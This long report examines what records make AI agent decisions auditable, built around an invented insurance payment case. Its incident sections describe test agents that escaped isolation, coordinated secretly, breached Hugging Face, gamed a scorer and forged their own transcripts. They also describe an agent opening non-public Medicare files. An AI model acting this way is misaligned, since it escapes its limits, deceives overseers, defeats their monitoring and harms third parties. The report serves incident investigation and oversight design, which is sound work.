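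People may be able to read less of later models' reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear other companies will take the technique further, until people can't follow the models' reasoning at all. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design didn't cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning.

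A company may not receive an agent's full reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5.

### Why incomplete reasoning is still worth keeping

Suppose the claims agent's reasoning includes the sentence "1,900 is below the limit of 2,000." It doesn't name version 3, so a strict judge would call it unfaithful. But an investigator who knows that only version 3 set it at 2,000 euros can tell where the limit came from.

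The strongest evidence for keeping such text is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gave three models clues to mathematics problems that they couldn't otherwise solve, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Another model, which hadn't seen the clues, then read the reasoning and the answer and judged whether the first model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of the runs without one. It did almost as well with clues simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down, even though the models often didn't mention those clues.

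When the clue was too complicated to use without written working, the reasoning was almost always faithful in the looser sense that it either showed the main steps or mentioned the clue. METR found only three possible exceptions in 21,272 such runs. A model that needs to write out its steps can't easily omit them. The same may still be true of Astra, since OpenAI found no sign that it can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. But Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing anything, so fewer tasks will force it to show its steps.

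METR tested models from 2025 with an unusual prompt that pushed them to use the clues, and the prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often. Even a detector this good would need a person to check its flags. If 100 out of 10,000 runs relied on a forbidden source, the detector would flag 99 of them, but it would also flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

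A model can also leave an influence out of its reasoning by chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) had models answer the same hinted questions many times. The share of cases in which at least one attempt mentioned the professor hint rose steadily with the number of attempts. After 16 attempts, it was close to 90% for one small model but still below half for two others. The insurer's record contains only one attempt, so the fact that the agent's reasoning doesn't mention version 3 is weak evidence that version 3 didn't matter.

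*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same result. An insurer could apply the second measure to a sample of settlements by having a clerk try to get from the stated reasoning to the proposed sum. The reasoning is incomplete if the clerk can't. Reasoning that passes this test is a good justification for the sum, but the model may still have reached the sum in another way.

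### What a replay needs

An investigator who doesn't want to rely on the model's account can try to run the agent again. A replay of the claims run would need at least these items from 3 March:

- **The model's exact version.** A product name isn't enough. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models in Astra's system card may come from later versions of those models.
- **The full prompt at each model call.**
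- **The settings**, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token.
- **Every tool reply**, in order.

The replay has to use the stored replies in place of the real tools. Otherwise the guideline tool would return version 4, and submitting the proposal might pay the customer twice. But stored replies are enough only if the agent makes the same calls as before. If it requests a document it didn't request in March, there is no stored reply to return.

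OpenAI dealt with this problem when it compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex. It kept each earlier conversation fixed, had the new model produce the final turn, and used a language model to simulate the tools' replies. To check the simulation's realism, OpenAI asked another model to tell the original runs from the simulated ones. That model mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where a perfect imitation would score 50%. OpenAI used the method to estimate how often models misbehave. Invented tool replies would be a bigger weakness if the method were used to examine a single disputed payment.

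### Same prompt, different answer

Even with everything stored, a replay may not give the same output. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally draws one at random. The same prompt often gives different text even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most probable token.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A model's server processes requests from many customers together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost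 equally probable tokens ranks first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text can differ too.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured how much a model's answers to the same request vary. The researchers sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

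The researchers then rewrote parts of the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. With this batch-invariant software, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26 with the new software, which Thinking Machines had done little to optimise. An insurer might accept that delay for an agent that handles payments.

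The insurer would have to use batch-invariant software from the start, though. If the original run took place on an ordinary server, the insurer can't reproduce it exactly by switching later, because the result depended on how busy the server was. The hardware and software versions also have to match. Alnasir similarly points out that containers, which package a program with its software environment, don't guarantee identical results on the specialised chips that run AI models.

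An exact replay would confirm that this model and prompt produce a proposal of 1,900 euros, which is a useful check on the record. But it would also reproduce the stated reasoning, with the same omissions.

### When the provider retires the model

If the insurer rents its model from a provider, it can replay the run only while the provider still offers that version. After that, the insurer can read the record but can't run new tests on the model that made the decision. It could run the old prompt on the successor model, but similar behaviour would be only weak evidence about the original.

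A company that runs a downloadable model on its own servers can keep a copy of the model, along with the software and access to suitable hardware. A company that rents a model could negotiate continued access for investigations, or at least test disputed decisions before the provider retires the model. Testing before retirement doesn't help with complaints that arrive later.

### Changing one input

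OpenAI points out that when a monitor infers from Astra's reasoning why Astra acted, the judgement is "necessarily not causal". A counterfactual rerun gives causal evidence because it changes one input and compares the outputs, as a hint experiment does.

In the claims run, the guideline enters the prompt just before the model call that produces the proposal. The insurer can keep everything up to that point and rerun only the rest, with the payment system disconnected. It doesn't need identical outputs, because it can repeat each version many times and compare the counts. Suppose that it gets these invented results, where a payment means a proposal to pay the full 1,900 euros:

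| Guideline in the prompt | Reruns | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 (limit 2,000 euros) | 20 | 19 |
| Version 4 (limit 1,500 euros) | 20 | 2 |

The share of payments falls from 95% to 10%. If the guideline made no difference and the 21 payments fell at random among the 40 reruns, the probability of 19 or more being in the first group would be about 3 in 100 million. This is strong evidence that the guideline influences what this model proposes for this claim, whether or not the stated reasoning mentions it.

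It doesn't yet show which part of the guideline matters, since the two versions may differ in more than the limit. To find out, the insurer could run a third set using version 3 with only the limit changed. The guideline also need not be the only influence. If the repair invoice had been for 1,700 euros, the proposal would probably have changed too.

If the insurer replaced the guideline and the agent's proposal stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret. The agent might still propose 1,900 euros because its memory also contained a note with the 2,000-euro limit. Either source could be enough to produce that proposal, so changing one at a time would make both look irrelevant.

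The two payments under version 4 suggest that the agent sometimes exceeds the limit even when it has the current guideline, so removing version 3 from the server wouldn't prevent every payment over the limit.

The reruns can't establish whether the payment on 3 March depended on the old guideline, because nobody can repeat that exact run with a different one. But the payment rates limit the probability that it did. If the rates of 95% and 10% are exact, then out of 100 runs like the original, 95 would lead to a payment with version 3 and 10 with version 4. Even if all 10 are among the 95, the other 85 payments would not have happened with the new guideline, which is 85 / 95, or about 89%. At most 90 of the 95 payments could depend on the old guideline, or about 95%, because only 90 runs would end without a payment under version 4. So the probability that this payment depended on the old guideline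 is between about 89% and 95%.

With only 20 reruns in each group, however, the rates are imprecise. The true rate could be as low as 75% with version 3 and as high as 32% with version 4. At those rates, the lower figure falls from 89% to about 58%. More reruns would narrow the range, but they wouldn't help if the conditions differed from those of 3 March, for example because the provider had updated the model or a note in the agent's memory was missing from the log.

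## What could investigators reconstruct after real incidents?

The insurer has to explain one run and one payment, but in July 2026 investigators had to explain the behaviour of about 1,200 AI agents at once. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which it never meant to release, could attack software. It intended each agent to work alone and without open internet access, but many found a way to leave one another messages. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

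OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers each investigated, and they worked from different records.

| Record | Who held it | What it helped to establish | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security alerts from June and July | OpenAI | That agents were misusing OpenAI's own systems | Any link to Hugging Face |
| Log of the intruder's actions, with over 17,000 events | Hugging Face | What the intruder did and which credentials it touched | Which model was behind it |
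| The agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries | OpenAI | How the agents worked together | Messages sent by other routes |
| Transcripts of about 1,300 runs, with the agents' reasoning | OpenAI | What each agent did and the reasons it stated | The time of each action, and some lost activity |

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company explains that it uses a language model to sort through security data, and that several signals together revealed the problem earlier that week. The intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that responses had been slower at weekends.

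OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Its technical report of 26 August gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to a test in which agents were using such a board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of a server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.
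- On 19 July, another alert reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. About five and a half hours later, responders began to stop the runs.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

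OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July. That was nine days after the intrusion began, 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the first observation in May. The discovery also depended partly on luck, because the 19 July alert concerned other activity that had contributed nothing to the intrusion. Without that alert, the discovery might have taken longer.

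OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of agents in training and testing with software it had previously used mainly for internal coding agents. It says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but an incident is easier to detect after studying it. An earlier alert might not have changed the outcome, because on 27 June the responders received an alert, found the message board and let the test continue.

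### How the two companies matched their evidence

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

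The match depended on both companies' evidence. OpenAI had the credentials but couldn't tell from them alone that they came from the incident Hugging Face had disclosed. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the actions but no record of the tests behind them. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the server's address, so it isn't clear whether Hugging Face could have identified the source sooner. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI named its models as the source five days after Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party.

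### Reading the intruder's log

Hugging Face used language models to read its log of more than 17,000 events, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first sent the log to commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The company advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

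On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account from the company, which had by then rebuilt about 17,600 actions from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox. It had also narrowed the answer to five datasets and some technical data about search queries.

### What the outsiders could see

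OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail:

- They received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.
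- They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They couldn't put questions to the internal research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It limited them to 30 word-for-word excerpts of reasoning, whereas their private version had more than 100.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that some of its judgement calls were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. Investigators who can demand records by law have less reason to worry about losing access.

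OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the earlier message boards, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication. The dates of the missed alerts therefore rest on OpenAI's account, and an outsider would probably most want to verify those.

This was a narrow inquiry by METR's own standard. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.

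### Finding out what was missing

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the team about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This search missed most of the evidence, though it seems a sensible way to collect it.

The team discovered the gap by comparing the message board with the transcripts. It drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team could find the writer of only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced 25%. Allowing for writers that the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

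OpenAI then used a simpler rule to select a second set of 1,196 transcripts, providing every run in the period that had accessed the message board. The team combined the two sets and repeated the test on 100 new messages. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely writer for six more. METR concludes that the agents in its final set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. On its own, this sample supports a slightly weaker claim, because a true share of 95.3% would still produce one miss or none in 100 about one time in 20.

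Even in the final set, some transcripts stopped early, and others lacked short stretches because the agent's computing environment had been reset. These resets also wiped part of the agent's own memory. One agent found messages on the board and reasoned that it had written them, though it didn't remember doing so. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

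### Transcripts without times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI told the team it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, nobody could tell from the transcripts which agent had an idea first and which agents copied it.

The team estimated when actions happened using the real times in the transcript, which appeared whenever an agent had checked the clock or received a dated reply from a website. The team spaced the other actions evenly between these times. For example, if an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:10, with nine actions in between, the method would put those actions one minute apart.

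To test the method, the team hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, which makes the gaps between them short. Many of the clues existed only because agents had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to, so the record would have been harder to date if the isolation had worked.

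### Agents that altered their own transcripts

The agents had a reason to tamper with the evidence. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, although OpenAI had set up no such check.

Some agents learned to make a tool call return false output, or to run a different command from the one shown. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded reply is "SPOOFTEST". METR found at least 96 transcripts with forged entries, about 7% of the set. All of these forgeries were small tests and easy to spot. METR can't rule out subtler ones, because a good forgery would be hard to detect. However, the agents had to set up each forgery first, and the setup was visible in the transcript.

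OpenAI writes that when it observed tampering with tool-call records, the tampering never affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. But METR found forged output in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI was referring only to training. An auditor would need to know which log is the master copy and whether an agent can influence what goes into it. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because it would have protected the forged output from later changes just as it protected the real output.

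The agents also tried to delete earlier entries. METR found no case where they succeeded during the period it examined. But OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access, so METR can't fully rule out later changes to it.

### Software read most of the evidence

The message board held 1.2 million entries, but about 87% of them were fragments of files, because the agents had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. After the team put the fragments back together, there were about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages.

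The transcripts were the larger problem, since many ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 240 words a minute would need 52 hours for a single transcript and about 34 working years for all 1,300.

The team therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents went through every transcript twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the team could absorb. The team had no time to read or use much of the final results from three of the twelve searches, including those on how agents formed teams and how they evaded security checks.

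METR lists several errors by its software. One of its agents left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed the forged tool calls, which the team found only through follow-up work and another search. The software's analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent whose transcript it covered. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

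GPT-5.6 Sol also had a kind of conflict of interest, because it was one of the two models involved in the incident. METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading account of what it read. METR noticed no lies but isn't confident that it would have detected them. Using a different company's model would have reduced this risk, though Hugging Face's experience suggests that that model's filters might have blocked the work.

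### What were the agents looking for?

The investigators agree on most of what happened but not on the agents' aim. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI likewise describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR, however, concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

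Hugging Face's log fits either account, because the five datasets that the agents opened had names linked to the tests and their solutions, and such files could hold answers as well as clues about scoring. METR based its conclusion on the messages and the reasoning. Many agents had written that their task was impossible, and they had already worked out the expected answers but lacked a way to make those answers look honestly earned.

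METR probably has the better evidence on this point, because it could follow the plan through the agents' messages before the intrusion began. Stated reasoning can leave out real influences, and software chose most of the passages the team read. But here the reasoning matches what the agents were doing at the time, including days of work on forging transcripts. An investigator with only a log of actions couldn't have told the two aims apart.

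METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, around the start of 12 July. Its investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, although OpenAI's review found that similar conduct had earned rewards in training and become more common.

### Two shorter cases

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Better monitoring might have helped OpenAI find out sooner, but no log could have shortened the 10 to 40 days it then took to tell the government. The people whose files were at stake depended on OpenAI both to detect the access and to report it.

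In the other case, the security researcher Zack Korman reported in August 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, could summarise a file without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault but didn't plan to notify customers. Korman reported a weakness rather than an actual case of misuse. But a company checking its older logs can't treat a missing entry as proof that no employee used Copilot to read a confidential file, and it has no reason to doubt the logs unless it has heard of the fault.

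### Missing, unread or held by somebody else

| What was hard to establish | Where the difficulty lay |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI's agents were escaping their limits | Staff saw the signs and underestimated them |
| Who was behind the intrusion into Hugging Face | The evidence was split between companies |
| When each agent acted | The transcripts lacked the times |
| What some agents did before a reset | The record was lost |
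| How the agents formed teams | The investigators had too little time to read the analysis |
| Whether Copilot had read a file | The log could lack the entry |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had enough evidence by 27 June to know that agents were using a message board, but it had nobody who recognised the danger and had a clear duty to stop the test. More logging wouldn't have fixed this. The facts Hugging Face was missing existed but belonged to another company. Of these cases, only the Copilot fault had an absent record as its central problem.

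These cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. An incident becomes public only if people notice it and decide to disclose it. People often don't notice an incident when the agent leaves no record, so missing data is probably more common than published cases suggest. The Hugging Face investigators also had advantages that most companies lack: raw reasoning from over a thousand runs, specialists in reading it and hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. An insurer with default tracing and a 10% sample would have far less to work with.

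## What would an auditable record of an agent's decisions contain?

Before its agent runs, the insurer has to decide what each record will contain, to avoid the gaps that held up the Hugging Face investigation. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) lists five things to record: what the agent observed, the action it proposed, the decision under the company's policy, the tool that executed and the outcome. *DNative-Twin* (2026) adds the person who commits or changes the agent's recommendation, and the grant of authority that permits the action. An auditor settling a dispute over 1,900 euros needs more detail than this.

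### The fields

| Field | Question for the auditor | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and requester | Who asked for this, and where did the instruction come from? | An employee's instruction looks the same as text the agent found in a document |
| Agent, model and configuration versions | Which system made the decision? | The insurer can blame a version that nobody can identify |
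| Delegated authority and its limits | Was the agent allowed to do this? | An unauthorised action looks like a permitted one |
| Inputs, with versions and origins | What information did the agent have? | Nobody can trace the outdated guideline |
| Rule applied and rule in force | What standard did the action have to meet? | The auditor can reconstruct the payment but can't judge it |
| Options rejected, where available | What else did the agent or its software consider? | Refused attempts and better alternatives disappear |
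| Tool call and parameters | What exactly did the agent ask for? | The log shows a call to the payment system without the amount or the payee |
| Confirmed effect | Did it happen? | A request can pass for a completed payment |
| Links to earlier and later records | What led to this, and what followed from it? | Other payments with the same fault stay hidden |
| Integrity seal | Has anybody changed the record? | An outsider has to take the insurer's word for it |

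The first field needs more than a name, because an agent can pick up instructions from text it retrieves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a purchasing agent that places forty bad orders. The agent's identity and permissions are valid, but the instruction came from a supplier's catalogue page, not the buyer. A record that named only the buyer would point to the wrong person. The book therefore recommends that software label each instruction by its source. An attack that plants a false instruction might also corrupt the label, so an auditor can't rely on the label completely.

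An auditable record would also contain the agent's own guesses, since these are inputs to its decisions. The same book simulates an agent that handles loans and guesses from customers' names whether they are women. At the same repayment risk, the agent proposed measures such as freezing an account 6 percentage points more often for customers it took to be women. The imagined lender has no field for gender, so an auditor could find this pattern only if the record included the agent's guess. However, the bias was built into the simulation, and a real model may use a characteristic without naming it.

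The rule field needs two entries, one for the rule the agent used and one for the rule in force. To fill in the second, the software has to look up which version of the guideline applies in the document system. If it does this when the agent makes its proposal, it can hold the payment if the two rules differ, so filling in the field at that point could have prevented the error.

Rejected options may appear in the model's stated reasoning or in refusals by the surrounding software. The refusals are more reliable because the stated reasoning is often incomplete. If the agent had first proposed 2,300 euros and a program had blocked it, the record should contain that attempt as well as the proposal for 1,900.

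Nian and colleagues distinguish between tool calls that a log covers and tool calls that an investigator can recover from it. Suppose the insurer logs all four tool calls in the claims run but omits their parameters and replies. The log covers 100% of the calls, but nobody can recover what the agent asked for. They propose scoring coverage and recoverability separately, which would stop a vendor from presenting high coverage as recoverability.

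A record of an action's effect should start before the action does. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes software that makes one entry before each action, another after it and a third if an error occurs. If the server crashes between the first two entries, an investigator can see from the first that the action may have gone through. Yu's description calls for the parameters of each tool call, but the short code sample omits them and records only the time, the session, the function name, the stage and the details of any error. A developer who copied the sample would log every call without the details needed to reconstruct it. These entries don't prove that money moved, so the insurer should add the bank's confirmation.

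### The clerk's review

A name and the word "approved" tell an auditor very little. The insurer should record at least the following about each human check:

- **Who reviewed the proposal**, and what authority they had at the time.
- **What they saw.** The insurer can store the text on the screen, or the data and the version of the screen layout, so that somebody can rebuild it later.
- **How long they took**, including how many other proposals they handled in that time.
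- **What they changed**, with the values before and after.
- **Whether they could refuse**, and what would have happened if they had.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes part of this for people who check AI-written descriptions of data. Its decision record stores the result, how the scores changed during review, and each edit a person made. The evidence has the same session identifier as the decision, so one query can return the whole history. A company could search across records to see which agent's arguments people reject most often or how long reviews take. The insurer could search the same way for clerks who had never changed a proposal, then check whether the proposals were good or the clerks had stopped reading them.

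The time spent on a review is better evidence that it was careless than that it was careful. Nobody can read a claim file in four seconds, but a clerk who has the file open for ten minutes may not be reading it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking reviewers for a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Clerks could paste in the same reason every time, but an auditor would notice 40 identical reasons.

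It is harder to record whether the clerk could refuse a proposal. A "reject" button isn't enough if the clerk has to meet a target that leaves no time to use it. In the book's loan example, one person reviews about 300 proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each over eight hours without a break. That is less than half the time participants needed to judge one answer in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The insurer should therefore keep a record of the clerk's targets for that month and how many proposals clerks refused.

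These entries are also a way to monitor employees, and a manager could use them to blame the clerk for an error caused by a badly designed screen. The book argues that the company stays accountable whoever clicked the button, and that routine approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between a company that uses an agent and the person who reviews its work. A record of what the clerk saw can show either that the clerk ignored a warning or that the screen didn't display one.

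### Tallam's evidence record

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes placing a rule-based program between agents and the systems they use. Tallam calls this program the reasoning plane, though it has no part in the agent's own reasoning. The program decides what to do about each proposed action, and controls on the network, identities, devices and data carry out the decision. It can allow, deny, pause, defer or modify the action, narrow the agent's permissions, pass the matter to a person, or roll back an earlier step.

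For each action a, the program creates an evidence record:

e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

| Symbol | Contents | Possible entry in the claims case |
|---|---|---|
| Π | The chain of delegation, with each party's permissions | The claims manager, then the claims agent |
| D(a) | The program's decision and its instructions to the four controls | Ask a person before paying |
| C | The policy clauses behind the decision | "A person must approve every payment" |
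| R | Whether each control did as instructed | Data controls limited the agent's search to settlement documents |
| χ | Identifiers that link the record to related ones | The customer's request and the bank transfer |
| μ | The integrity seal | A signature and a place in a hash chain |

The delegation chain is the strongest part of this design. If Kᵢ is the set of permissions that party i holds, the permissions available at the end of the chain are those that every party has and that haven't expired:

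K*(Π) = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose the claims manager may read claims, propose settlements and approve payments. The manager lets the claims agent read claims and propose settlements, and the claims agent lets a second agent read claims. The second agent can only read claims, because that is the only permission all three share. An auditor can check this from the record without asking what the manager intended.

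Tallam also claims that anyone who re-evaluates the recorded chain, action and clauses will get the same decision, D(a). This applies to the rule-based program, not the language model. In the claims case, a rerun would confirm that the rules required a person's approval, but it wouldn't show whether 1,900 euros was a fair settlement.

The six items in the record are not enough to support even this narrower claim. In arguing for it, Tallam assumes that the rerun also has the whole policy and the session state (what the agent has already done). Suppose a rule forbids outside emails after an agent has read a confidential file. Without the session state, the rerun would allow an email that the original program had blocked. The rerun also needs the time of the original decision, because the program starts by removing expired permissions. If the insurer keeps only the clauses that the program used,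 nobody can check whether the program overlooked another. The insurer could fix this by adding the session state, the time and the version of the full policy to each record.

A different weakness in the claims case is that none of the six items lists the documents the agent read, although Tallam says a record should establish which data an action touched. The entry for the data controls may show which documents the agent was allowed to search, but not that it opened version 3 of the guideline. Tallam also leaves open how to capture a person's decision after the program asks for it. A record could therefore contain all six items and still omit both the old guideline and the clerk's 40 approvals.

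### A lineage record with eight stages

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* starts from eight questions an investigator should be able to answer: why the agent acted; which source, model, memory, permission and tool it used; who approved the action; and what changed. Its decision-action lineage record has eight stages, each with a minimum set of fields. The table's third column matches the stages to the questions.

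| Stage | Minimum fields | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Dataset, version, basis of consent | Which source? |
| Retrieval | Passages, their ranking, the access filter | Which source? |
| Inference | Model, its version, prompt version, a score for how well the sources support the answer | Which model? |
| Recommendation | Source of the instruction, hash of the reasoning | Why? |
| Decision | Who adopted it, what override was available, result of the approval check | Who approved? |
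| Action | Tool, permission, access token, value, reversibility | Which tool and permission? |
| Effect | Change to records, other party, whether a rollback took place | What changed? |
| Feedback | Outcome, memory written, use in retraining | Which memory? |

When one agent passes work to another, the book adds an entry for the handoff. In its invented example, a public complaints system receives a malicious attachment containing an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. One agent summarises the attachment, and a second asks the software to give a third the refund tool and the right to make payments. The second agent has no payment rights to pass on, so the software grants the third only permission to update the complaint. The entry records what the second agent requested, what the software granted and that the instruction came from retrieved content. An investigator can see from this that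 something outside the chain of delegation tried to obtain a payment.

This design would handle version 3 of the guideline better than Tallam's, because it records the passages the agent retrieved and the version of the source. But it doesn't require the date a source stopped applying. Its "why" identifies where an instruction came from, which doesn't establish what influenced the model. A hash of the reasoning is useful only if somebody has kept the text. The feedback stage covers memory the agent wrote but not memory it read, so an investigator would need the book's separate record for individual requests, which includes both.

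The book notes that a human reviewer is likely to be blamed for a failure unless the record shows what she could see. Yet its minimum fields, which include her identity and power to override, leave out what was on her screen and how long she spent on the review. The insurer would have to add these itself, whichever design it chose.

### What has anyone tested?

Tallam implemented the core of the design and tested it with simulated agents and controls. In 5,000 random delegation chains, the program always calculated permissions correctly and rejected every attempt to pass on a permission that the delegating party didn't have. Its checks took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, so the rules themselves would hardly slow an agent down. When Tallam deleted one random record from each of 2,000 logs, a hash chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions, and a hash chain whose latest hash was regularly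 attested revealed all of them.

Tallam also tested whether an auditor with only some of the records could set limits on what an agent might have done. In 1,000 artificial workflows, the reconstruction never left out a real action. But a reconstruction that allowed for every possible action would also pass this test. How far the records narrow the possibilities matters more, and the results don't include a figure for that. By Tallam's definition, the range of possible actions should narrow or stay the same as more records arrive, but Tallam reports that the reconstruction "never shrank". The test may have measured something else, such as the list of confirmed actions.

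The tests in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* are smaller. Its policy program gave the right answer in all 12 test cases. A separate simulation assumes an 8% chance at each handoff that an agent gains authority it shouldn't have. After eight handoffs, 48.7% of tasks (1 − 0.92⁸) include an action outside the agent's authority. Limiting each agent's permissions to a subset of the previous agent's lowers this to 3.16%, and checking them again at the tool call lowers it to 0.32%. The simulation's inputs are invented, so these percentages illustrate the argument but don't measure real systems.

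Neither work tests its record with auditors or in a live company. The book sets its readers an exercise that would make a good test. They attack an agent system, try to answer the eight questions from the record alone, and count each one they can't answer as a further fault. The insurer could do this with ten old claims before buying anything.

### The completed record for the 1,900-euro payment

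The table combines the ten fields with the clerk's review. As before, all the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request and requester | Storm claim 20718, submitted by the customer on 2 March; the claims system started the run |
| Versions | Claims agent 2.3, with the exact model version, settings and standing instructions |
| Authority | The claims manager allows the agent to propose storm settlements of up to 5,000 euros; the agent may not pay them |
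| Inputs | Claim form, policy, repair invoice for 1,900 euros, guideline version 3; each with its source and hash |
| Rule applied | Guideline version 3, limit 2,000 euros |
| Rule in force | Guideline version 4, limit 1,500 euros, since 1 March |
| Options rejected | None recorded |
| Tool call | 3 March, 10:14: submit a proposal to pay 1,900 euros to the customer's account |
| Reviewer | A named clerk, who may approve up to 2,500 euros within the guideline in force |
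| What the reviewer saw | A one-line summary without the guideline's version |
| Time and result | 40 proposals in 160 seconds; no changes; approved at 11:32 |
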